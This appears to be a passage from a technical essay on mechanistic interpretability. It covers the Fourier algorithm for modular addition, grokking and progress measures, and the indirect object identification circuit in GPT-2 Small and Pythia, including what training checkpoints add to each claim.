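A smaller case is easy to check by hand. Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the answer is 1. With frequency 1, w is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine for 3 are −0.90 and 0.43, and those for 5 are −0.22 and −0.97. The identities give

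cos(w·8) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin(w·8) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the angle of the number 1. Scoring every possible answer, with frequency 1 and then with frequency 2, gives:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
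| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the runners-up score 0.62. With frequency 2 added, the right answer scores 2 and the runners-up score 0.40, because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score poorly at the other.

With 113 numbers, the extra frequencies matter much more, because with any single frequency the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.998. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets that score, but at frequency 35 it gets −0.990.

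### Evidence from the finished network

To find the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embedding, which splits a list of 113 numbers into a constant and waves of 56 frequencies. Only six frequencies were present in substantial amounts, whereas an embedding that didn't rely on waves would be spread over all of them. Later parts of the network used five of the six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the paper calls the key frequencies.

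The same five key frequencies appeared at the output. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, were enough to rebuild the matrix that turns neuron activations into logits, with an error below 0.55 per cent. Along each direction, the activations closely followed cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), as step 2 requires, and a single wave explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance.

Attention can do the hard part of the algorithm, which is multiplying a wave in *a* by a wave in *b*. In two of the four heads, the attention weight and the vector it multiplies both varied as waves of the same frequency, so their product contained the terms needed for the trigonometric identities. The other two heads mainly made the embeddings larger.

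The researchers then compared the whole formula with the network's output of about 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of a, b and c. A weighted sum of five cosines, with one fitted coefficient per key frequency, explained 95 per cent of the logits' variance. So few coefficients would be very unlikely to fit that many values this well by accident.

Ablations showed that the network relies on these waves. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting the ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

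The simplified network does better than the real one. The waves evidently do the useful computation, but the real network also contains something that slightly interferes with it. The algorithm is therefore a very good but incomplete description of the network.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more runs with different seeds. Each network used a different set of three or four key frequencies. Networks with two layers, other moduli or more training data also used versions of the algorithm if they were trained with weight decay and generalised.

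None of this evidence came from checkpoints. The network was small, but Neel Nanda said on the AXRP podcast that working out the algorithm took a week and a half of staring at the weights, and refining it took another week or two.

### Two measures for earlier checkpoints

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much each checkpoint relied on it. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while a mechanism forms. To compute either one, they first ran a checkpoint on all 12,769 input pairs (a, b) and split the logits into waves in a and b.

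- Restricted loss keeps only the constant and the waves the algorithm uses. For each key frequency these are the four products of cos(wa) or sin(wa) with cos(wb) or sin(wb), which makes 20 terms in total. The researchers set everything else to zero and measure the loss on the test pairs.
- Excluded loss does the opposite. The researchers set the key-frequency terms to zero, keep everything else, and measure the loss on the training pairs.

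When the restricted loss is low, the algorithm can already solve the task on its own. A high excluded loss means the network can no longer get its training examples right without the algorithm.

This reading assumes that memorised information is spread thinly over all the frequencies, so that deleting five of them barely affects it. Nanda told AXRP that this assumption isn't entirely obvious but is probably fine in practice. The procedure is also an unusual ablation because it edits the finished table of outputs for all pairs without running the network again. Nanda called the procedure "reasonable to take issue with".

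### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, the two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls with training loss |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
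| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During memorisation, deleting the key frequencies makes little difference, so the network isn't using the algorithm yet. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the training and test losses barely change, but excluded loss rises steadily, so the network is increasingly using the algorithm to produce its training answers. The sum of squared weights also falls, as one would expect if weight decay favours the change. This sum drops sharply in the cleanup phase as the network loses what it memorised.

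Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup because memorisation causes errors on new pairs. The memorising part of the network agrees with the algorithm on training pairs, but on test pairs it has no correct answer stored and still raises the logits of some wrong answers. Suppose it adds 9 to the logit of a wrong answer while the algorithm adds 4 to the right one. If the algorithm's contribution doubles to 8, the network still answers wrongly. If the memorised contribution then falls from 9 to 7, the answer becomes correct. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so it can stay flat while the logits change gradually and then rise quickly.

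This explains how a gradual change can have a sudden effect, but not why cleanup is so fast. Nanda told AXRP that the paper hadn't rigorously explained this. One guess was a feedback loop, in which removing some of the memorised solution weakens the pressure to keep the rest.

The last two phases, circuit formation and cleanup, are also not cleanly separated. The paper places circuit formation well before grokking, but restricted loss drops considerably further during cleanup, so the algorithm is still improving while test accuracy rises.

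### Grading the two halves

Nanda studied the final network first, and told AXRP that "what happened during training just fell out". The grades follow the same division.

| Claim | Support left without checkpoints | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The finished network adds by combining waves at five key frequencies | All of it: weights, activations and ablations | Unused |
| Other seeds and set-ups lead to versions of the same algorithm | All of it: finished networks from repeated and altered runs | Unused |
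| The network memorises, then forms the circuit, then removes what it memorised | None | Essential |
| The algorithm grows well before test accuracy jumps | None | Essential |
| Weight decay moves the network from memorising to the algorithm | Some: networks without weight decay or another regulariser did not generalise. Lost: the fall in squared weights, and excluded loss staying low in a run without weight decay | Corroborating |

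We can tell that the network grokked only from measurements made during training. With its final weights, the network is right on both training and test pairs, but so would be a network that had generalised immediately. Nanda and colleagues saw immediate generalisation when they trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the Fourier algorithm the "Clock" and found that other networks solve the same task differently. It mainly compares two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention learned the Clock, while the one with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight whatever the input, learned an algorithm the paper calls the "Pizza".

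With constant attention, a head can't multiply a wave in a by a wave in b. It can still average the two embeddings, which gives the point halfway between a and b on the circle's interior:

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The MLP layer does this by doubling the angle. Its neurons can easily compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

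In the example with modulus 7, the pairs 0 + 1 and 3 + 5 both give 1. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is at 25.7 degrees, 0.90 from the centre. The midpoint of 3 and 5 is on the opposite side, at 205.7 degrees, 0.62 from the centre. Doubling either angle gives 51.4 degrees, the angle of the number 1, after subtracting a full turn in the second case.

The two algorithms give different logits:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
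- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 0 + 1 and 3 + 5, while the Pizza gives it 0.90 and 0.62. The Pizza does worst when a and b are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues limited the constant-attention network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

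They told the algorithms apart with tests on finished networks. One test compares how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The two responses should match in a Pizza network, because averaging treats a and b alike, but generally differ in a Clock network, which uses multiplication. Their average cosine similarity was 99 per cent with constant attention and 33 per cent with ordinary attention. After the researchers isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

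A formula for the wrong algorithm can therefore still explain three-quarters of the variance. The 95 per cent that Nanda and colleagues reported remains impressive, but the fair baseline is what a rival formula would achieve, not zero.

Zhong and colleagues next trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention. The Clock dominated when attention was strong and the Pizza when it was weak, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Many solutions were neither, and only about 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged their embeddings in circles.

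Nanda and colleagues' 2023 account still holds for their own network, which had ordinary attention and whose heads visibly multiply waves. But the wider inference that small transformers in general learn modular addition this way fails. Nanda and colleagues varied the depth, the modulus and the amount of data, but not the strength of attention. Exposing this gap required altered training runs, but no checkpoints.

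The Pizza also shows that a progress measure can mislead if it assumes the wrong algorithm. Restricted loss keeps only products of waves at the key frequencies. In a Pizza network, most of the effect of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| lies in other terms, so restricted loss would replace this varying factor with its average, about 0.64. It would then measure the loss of a different algorithm, one without the Pizza's weakness on inputs where the factor is near zero.

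Zhong and colleagues make one suggestion about training history. The embedding of their constant-attention network had three further circles that contributed little to its answers. They conjecture that these circles formed early to cover the weak cases and that weight decay later pruned them. If so, the circles would be vestigial in Saphra's sense, but confirming this would require checkpoints.

### Why a network that fits its data keeps changing

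The three phases don't fully explain why the network ends up using the algorithm. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed that the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally large logits from smaller weights.

Training minimises the prediction loss plus ½αP², where P is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) and α sets the strength of weight decay. If a memorising circuit needs a norm of 30 to produce a given logit gap on the training examples, and a generalising circuit needs a norm of 20 to produce the same gap, their prediction losses are equal but their penalties are 450α and 200α. Training can therefore keep lowering the total by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, even when every training answer is already right.

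Grokking also requires the generalising circuit to be slower to learn than the memorising one, or there would be no delay. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with two circuits whose efficiency and learning speed they could set. It grokked when the generalising circuit was both slower and more efficient. When they made that circuit the less efficient one, the test loss never fell, and when they made the two equally fast, the test loss fell immediately.

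The theory becomes testable once the size of the training set comes in. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it should become less efficient as the set grows. A circuit that has learned the rule already handles new examples and should stay as efficient as before. At some critical size the two are equally efficient, and below it memorising should win. From this, Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on addition modulo 113:

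- Efficiency. They forced some networks to memorise by giving them random labels, and used others that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm. The memorising networks needed larger weights for the same logits as the training set grew, and the generalising ones didn't.
- Ungrokking. They took networks that had generalised and trained them further on a small subset of the data. Test accuracy collapsed to near zero once the subset was below a critical size.
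- Independence from weight decay. The theory says that the critical size depends on the two circuits' relative efficiency, not on the value of α. The collapse did occur at almost the same size for a range of weight-decay strengths.
- Semi-grokking. Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling test accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did.

Ungrokking is the most persuasive of these results. Researchers already knew that networks forget old tasks when they train on new ones, but here the network saw no new examples, only fewer of the old ones. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence because the theory allowed it without requiring it, few runs showed it, and the researchers guess that many of those runs would have generalised fully with more training.

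Little of this evidence about training comes from checkpoints. The efficiency test compares finished networks from altered runs, and the ungrokking tests compare a network before and after further training. Checkpoints are needed only to show that semi-grokking comes after a delay and to support the premise that the generalising circuit develops slowly. Varma and colleagues took that premise from Nanda and colleagues' progress measures.

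Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain grokking, because others have observed it without weight decay, where the argument about penalties doesn't apply. They suspect that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, but they didn't test this. They also suggest that efficiency might explain why in-context learning faded without weight decay and stayed strong with it in the experiments of Singh, Chan and colleagues.

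The theory also makes it harder to tell when a network has finished learning. Nanda and colleagues' networks had not generalised after 40,000 epochs when trained on 20 per cent of the pairs, about 2,550. Varma and colleagues put the critical dataset size below 1,500, and some of their runs lasted millions of epochs. If the same threshold applies to both set-ups, the networks that seemed to have settled on memorising would have generalised with more training.

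### Whether a measure can work without the final solution

Nanda and colleagues couldn't have computed restricted or excluded loss while the original run was in progress. Both measures depend on the key frequencies, which differ from run to run and which they found by examining each finished network. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually derive a progress measure from a completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

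Nanda and colleagues mention that one can avoid part of the problem by computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. This does not require knowing which frequencies the run will end up using, and they describe the resulting curves as broadly similar. Someone training a new network on modular addition could track this value and see the algorithm forming before test accuracy changed.

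They also tracked how concentrated the weights were in a few frequencies. This measure doesn't require knowing the key frequencies either, but it rises sharply only during cleanup, when test loss is already falling.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, propose an explanation that doesn't use Fourier transforms. They argue that once a network fits its training data, weight decay makes its embeddings more uniform. Whether this leads to good test accuracy depends on where the training pairs lie in the grid of all pairs, with a along one side and b along the other. For perfect accuracy, the training pairs must come within a certain number of steps of every test pair, so a badly spread training set can cap accuracy below 100 per cent. This adds to the efficiency theory, which deals with the number of examples but not their position.

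From this theory they derive a measure called the main embedding difference:

MED = (1/p) × Σ ‖φ(i+1) − φ(i)‖

Here p is the modulus, φ(i) is the embedding of the number i, and the sum runs over all p numbers. The measure is the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, and anyone can compute it during training.

Gu and colleagues report that the measure changes almost identically to the test loss. This makes it convenient for following grokking, but an early warning would have to change before the test loss does. Their definition of a progress measure requires only that one can tell from its value whether the phenomenon is occurring, which is also true of test accuracy.

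A fall in the measure may also mostly reflect weight decay making all the embeddings shorter. In Nanda and colleagues' network, successive numbers are not close together on most of the circles. At frequency 42, for example, each step covers about 134 degrees. If the five circles were equally large, the distance between successive embeddings would be about 1.67 times the length of an embedding, compared with 1.41 times for two embeddings in unrelated directions.

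| Measure | What one must know beforehand | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss, excluded loss | The algorithm and the run's key frequencies | Before the jump in test accuracy |
| Largest excluded loss over 56 frequencies | That the solution uses waves | Much like excluded loss |
| Concentration of weights in a few frequencies | That the solution uses waves | Slowly before the jump, sharply during it |
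| Sum of squared weights | Nothing | Smoothly before the jump, sharply during it |
| Main embedding difference | That successive numbers should have nearby embeddings | With the test loss |

The sum of squared weights is the only measure that requires no knowledge of the solution, but it is hard to interpret alone. A fall shows that the network is finding a way to fit its data with smaller weights, but not what that way is or whether it will generalise. The largest excluded loss is more informative, but researchers know to look for waves only because someone had already analysed a trained network. For a task nobody has analysed, neither measure would identify the mechanism that is forming. Barez and colleagues add that no one has yet shown that quantitative findings about grokking apply to large language models, which train on far more data and make far fewer passes through it.

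None of these measures can be used to predict when the jump will come. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own measures, and it applies to early warnings across the field. Their five runs all finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each, so even a complete set of checkpoints from one run would not have let them predict when the next one would grok.

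## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small is a language model released by OpenAI in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads, using only the finished model. Later researchers followed the same task through training in other models. They found that the models go through a stage of favouring the wrong name before they learn to solve the task, and that their method changes little once it has formed.

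### The task and its score

Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates, which they filled with random names, places and objects. One name appears once and is the right answer. The other appears twice. The score is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit of the right name − logit of the repeated name

Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. A difference of 3.56 means that "Mary" gets about 35 times as much probability as "John". The logit difference compares only the two names, so a model can score well even if it usually gives most of the probability to words that aren't names. GPT-2 Small gave the right name an average probability of 49 per cent.

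### How the circuit picks the name

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. The circuit does something similar:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where. Duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads reach the same result by attending to the token just after it, with the help of previous-token heads.
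2. At the last token, "to", the S-inhibition heads read this record (S stands for the subject, John). Their output changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
3. The name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit of the name they attend to.

In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Attention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
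| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | From the token after the first "John" to the first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Marks the repeat and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Marks the repeat and its position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From "to" to the second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
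| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From "to" to "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From "to" to "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | From "to" to one or more names | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

The negative name movers push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's predictions, which would avoid a very high loss when the model is wrong.

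### Path patching

Activation patching can show that a head matters, but not which later components use its output. To find out which ones do, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one head, the sender, through one chosen receiver, such as the query of a later head or the final residual stream from which the model computes its logits.

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and record all the activations. In the second version no name repeats, so nothing shows which one is the answer.
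2. Run the original sentence again, with the sender's output taken from the three-name version and every other head's output fixed at its original value. The MLP layers compute as usual.
3. Record the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the original sentence a last time with only the receiver set to that value, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

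If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2, the route from sender to receiver normally adds about 1.5.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. Three heads directly raised the logit difference and two directly lowered it. The three that raised it gave "Mary" an average of 59 per cent of their attention. To check whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

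Next, the researchers made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. These heads could be passing on which name repeats, or where its first occurrence is. To tell the two apart, the researchers took the heads' outputs from sentences in which one kind of information was reversed or replaced and the other was intact. The resulting logit differences roughly followed this formula:

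logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when the information is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 when the name is unrelated. With the right name but the wrong position, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The circuit therefore relies mainly on a pointer to the first "John".

The pointer comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position information in their outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name while keeping the position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. So these induction heads, which pass the standard test on repeated random tokens, do a different job here from the copying they are known for. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce the pointer.

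### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages over three-name sentences from the same template. This keeps what those sentences share, such as grammar, but removes information about which name repeats. In the formulas below, F is the average logit difference, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without a set of heads K.

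**Faithfulness** requires the circuit's logit difference, F(C), to be close to the full model's, F(M). F(M) was 3.56, and F(C), measured with every head outside the circuit ablated, was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's performance.

**Completeness** requires F(C∖K) to be close to F(M∖K) for every set K of heads in the circuit. The researchers saw the need for this test when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, the backup name movers, had taken over. A circuit that omits these backup heads can match the intact model but diverge from it when the same heads are removed from both.

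The circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole group, but badly when the researchers built K one head at a time to maximize the gap. The worst set produced a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The model must therefore have other ways of doing the task outside the 26 heads.

**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to make a difference in at least one situation. For example, removing induction head 5.5 after the other three induction heads lowers the circuit's logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. Each of the 26 heads had an effect of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference of 3.56, although some backup heads barely passed.

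A simpler circuit with half as many heads, and no negative or backup name movers, was about as faithful as the full circuit, so faithfulness alone doesn't show that a circuit is the right one. The full circuit also includes all the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running and mostly didn't explain. Removing every MLP layer after the first lowered the full model's logit difference to −1.1.

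The circuit led to a useful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the error rate rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the added sentence instead mentioned the name that was already repeated, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

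### The errors the circuit misses

GPT-2 Small gets less than 1 per cent of these sentences wrong, so the circuit could score well on average without explaining the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 26,000 sentences, including 225 that the model gets wrong. The 26-head circuit matched the model's answer on 99.3 per cent of the sentences the model got right, but on only 14.2 per cent of those the model got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit chose the right name.

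The researchers then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the errors, and added 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On the same test sentences, which the search had not used, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the errors and still matched 98.9 per cent of the correct answers. Random additions of similar structure reproduced between 17 and 41 per cent of the errors.

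Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with what the heads would carry for "snack", the enlarged circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. In many of these cases, the object had changed how strongly the S-inhibition heads suppressed the repeated name. The 2022 account gives no reason to expect that "gave a bone to" and "gave a snack to" could have different answers.

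Zhang and colleagues used only the final weights to find and partly fill this gap, which is the most serious in the original account so far.

### The one claim about training

The grade for checkpoints is *unused* because all the 2022 evidence about the circuit comes from ablating, patching or reading the weights of one finished model.

Wang and colleagues also make one untested guess about training. They suggest that the backup name movers exist because of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Checkpoints would show when the backup heads appeared, but dropout is active throughout training, so the timing would be little evidence of the cause. A better test would be to train the same model without dropout and see whether backup heads still form.

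### One algorithm, changing heads

Most models in use are trained further after someone first studies them, so it matters whether a circuit survives that training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for indirect object identification and three other tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The other tasks were choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a span of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject.

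Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components mattered, because path patching every model at every checkpoint would have been too slow. Each circuit was the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. They then used path patching to check what the heads in these circuits did.

Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of every size, just before or as the models learned the task. But individual heads didn't always keep their roles. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while the model's performance held steady.

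Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too by measuring three links at each checkpoint. These ran from the heads that directly affect the names to the logits, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and from the induction and duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads. For each link, they divided the effect of the expected heads by the effect of all the heads that could contribute to it. The share was above 70 per cent for the first link and generally above 50 per cent for the others, and it stayed fairly level in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

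The researchers identified the heads again at each checkpoint, so these shares could stay level even if one head replaced another. The shares are good evidence that the main algorithm persists, but they don't rule out other changes, because unidentified heads account for the remainder, which is sometimes large.

The Pythia circuits also differ from the one in GPT-2 Small. For example, the 160M model's circuit has no duplicate-token heads and detects the repeated name with induction heads alone. A more important difference is in the copy suppression heads, which lower the logit of an earlier word that the model is already likely to predict. In GPT-2 Small, these heads are the negative name movers and lower the logit of the correct name, but in Pythia they mostly lower the logit of the repeated name, which helps the model predict the correct one.

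Xu found that heads also replace one another in induction circuits, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports the same for subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B. Early in training, information about whether the subject is singular or plural travels mainly through head 15.7. Later it travels mainly through head 13.7, and the neurons that supply and use it also switch to the new route.

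The 2022 list of 26 heads may well therefore describe GPT-2 Small only as it was when training stopped, though the algorithm probably holds more widely. Tigges and colleagues needed checkpoints to show that the algorithm persists while the heads change. From finished Pythia models alone, they would have learned only that models of different sizes have similar circuits.

### An early preference for the wrong name

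Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm only at checkpoints where every type of head had already appeared. They regard circuits from earlier checkpoints, where the models do poorly, as generally not meaningful. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied this earlier period and traced the models' mistakes to a specific cause.

Guessing between the two names would give an accuracy of about 50 per cent. Pythia 160M starts near this level, but by step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, it ranks the right name higher in only 31.7 per cent of sentences. Its accuracy then recovers to nearly 100 per cent. The drop is not visible in the model's loss on ordinary text, which falls steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

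The model prefers the repeated name only relative to the correct one. At step 2,000, it gives the repeated name an average probability of 2.4 per cent and the correct name 1.2 per cent, and its top prediction is neither name on almost 99 per cent of sentences.

To locate the problem, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5, with its value from a sentence with a third name in that position. At step 2,000 this raised the logit difference from −0.753 to 0.200. In the finished model the same replacement lowered it from 3.790 to −0.333. The information at the second "John" therefore pushes the model towards the wrong answer early in training but is necessary for the right answer later.

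Replacing the same activations with random vectors of equal length had almost identical effects, 0.920 and −4.126. So the results come from destroying the information at that position, not from introducing another name. The researchers tried the random replacement at three other positions too, and none of them changed from harmful to helpful:

| Position replaced with random vectors | Change at step 2,000 | Change in the finished model |
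|---|---|---|
| First "John" | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Token after the first "John" | −0.815 | −4.450 |
| "Mary" | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Second "John" | +0.920 | −4.126 |

### Copying heads and the late suppressor

To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin used one set of sentences to pick out 21 heads in the 160M model that seemed to favour the repeated name at step 2,000. They tested these heads on sentences with different names and templates. Replacing each head's output with its average over sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.804. In another comparison, on different test sentences, the 21 heads had an effect of 1.092. The researchers also built 200 sets of other heads from the same layers, matched for how they attended to the names and how strongly they wrote to the output. None of these sets had an effect above 0.056.

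To check whether the heads copy a name or just boost whichever name repeats, the researchers changed only the information that the heads read from the first "John". When this information represented a different name, the logit of "John" fell by 2.025 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.257, which showed that the heads were copying.

One of the 21 is head 4.6, the temporary name mover that Tigges and colleagues identified. This makes sense because their test for name movers measures whether a head would copy a name it attended to, not whether it attends to the right one. At about 4 billion tokens, the model seems to have heads that can copy names but not yet a reliable way of choosing which name to copy.

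The missing part develops soon afterwards. Dahiya and Blondin found that removing head 8.9 does the most damage in the finished 160M model. From the last token, this head gives the second "John" 93 per cent of its attention and directly lowers the logit of "John". This makes it more like the copy suppression heads in Pythia than the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, which redirect other heads. Head 8.9 gives the second "John" less than 1 per cent of its attention at step 2,000 but 85 per cent by step 3,000, when the model's accuracy is recovering.

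To test whether this change could cause the recovery, the researchers took three Pythia models at the checkpoint where each had its lowest accuracy and replaced the suppressing head's weights with those from each model's finished version. They left all other weights unchanged.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step with the lowest accuracy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy at that step | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
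| Accuracy after the transplant | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Logit difference at that step | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Logit difference after the transplant | 0.849 | 1.876 | 0.984 |
| Logit difference in the finished model | 3.790 | 3.093 | 3.226 |
| Share of the gap closed | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

Transplanting eight random heads closed at most 11 per cent of the gap in any model. Multiplying the early head's output by factors of up to 16 left accuracy in the 160M model below 37 per cent, so the early head isn't simply a weaker version of the finished one.

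The transplant shows that the weights this head learns are enough to reverse the preference on many sentences. It doesn't show that the head alone causes the recovery in normal training, and much of the gap remains. In the 410M model, adding the final weights of eight heads that promote the right name raised the share of the gap closed from 67.9 to 88.1 per cent.

Removing the suppressing head from the finished model does not recover the early arrangement. In the finished 160M model, removing it lowers the logit difference from 3.790 to 1.131, but accuracy is still 78 per cent. The copying heads in that model also went from being harmful to helping over the course of training.

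The grades for the claims about Pythia therefore differ from the grade for the 2022 circuit:

| Claim | Support left without checkpoints | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| In the finished models, one head strongly suppresses the repeated name | All of it: attention, direct effects and ablation | Unused |
| The models favour the repeated name early in training | None | Essential |
| Copying heads contribute to this early preference | None: the harmful effect is gone from the finished models | Essential |
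| The suppressing head's development contributes to the recovery | Very little: ablation shows that the head helps the finished model, but not that the model lacked it earlier | Essential |

The last two claims rest on interventions, but these had to be run on early checkpoints, so the claims would still be unsupported without those checkpoints.

### How far the early stage extends

Dahiya and Blondin found the same dip in accuracy in nine more training runs of Pythia 160M, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights. Accuracy fell well below 50 per cent in all nine, to an average of 27.7 per cent. The dip also appeared with new names, new templates, two-token names and sentences the researchers wrote by hand.

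The evidence from other models is less detailed. Disrupting information about the repeated name also improved the predictions of other Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, early in training. In OLMo 1B, the effect reversed during training as it did in Pythia. Replacing the activations at the name's second mention raised the logit difference by only 0.045 early in training and lowered it by 5.137 at the end.

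Two replicas of GPT-2 Small, which Stanford researchers released with checkpoints in 2021, provide the closest comparison with the 2022 circuit. At step 1,500 both strongly favoured the repeated name, with logit differences of −1.475 and −1.741. Replacing the output of the head that would later suppress the repeated name made almost no difference then, but in the finished models it lowered the logit difference by 1.928 and 1.506. The suppressing head was 10.10 in one replica and 10.7 in the other, so the order of development was more consistent than the choice of head. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small probably went through a similar stage, although neither replica is the model that Wang and colleagues analysed.

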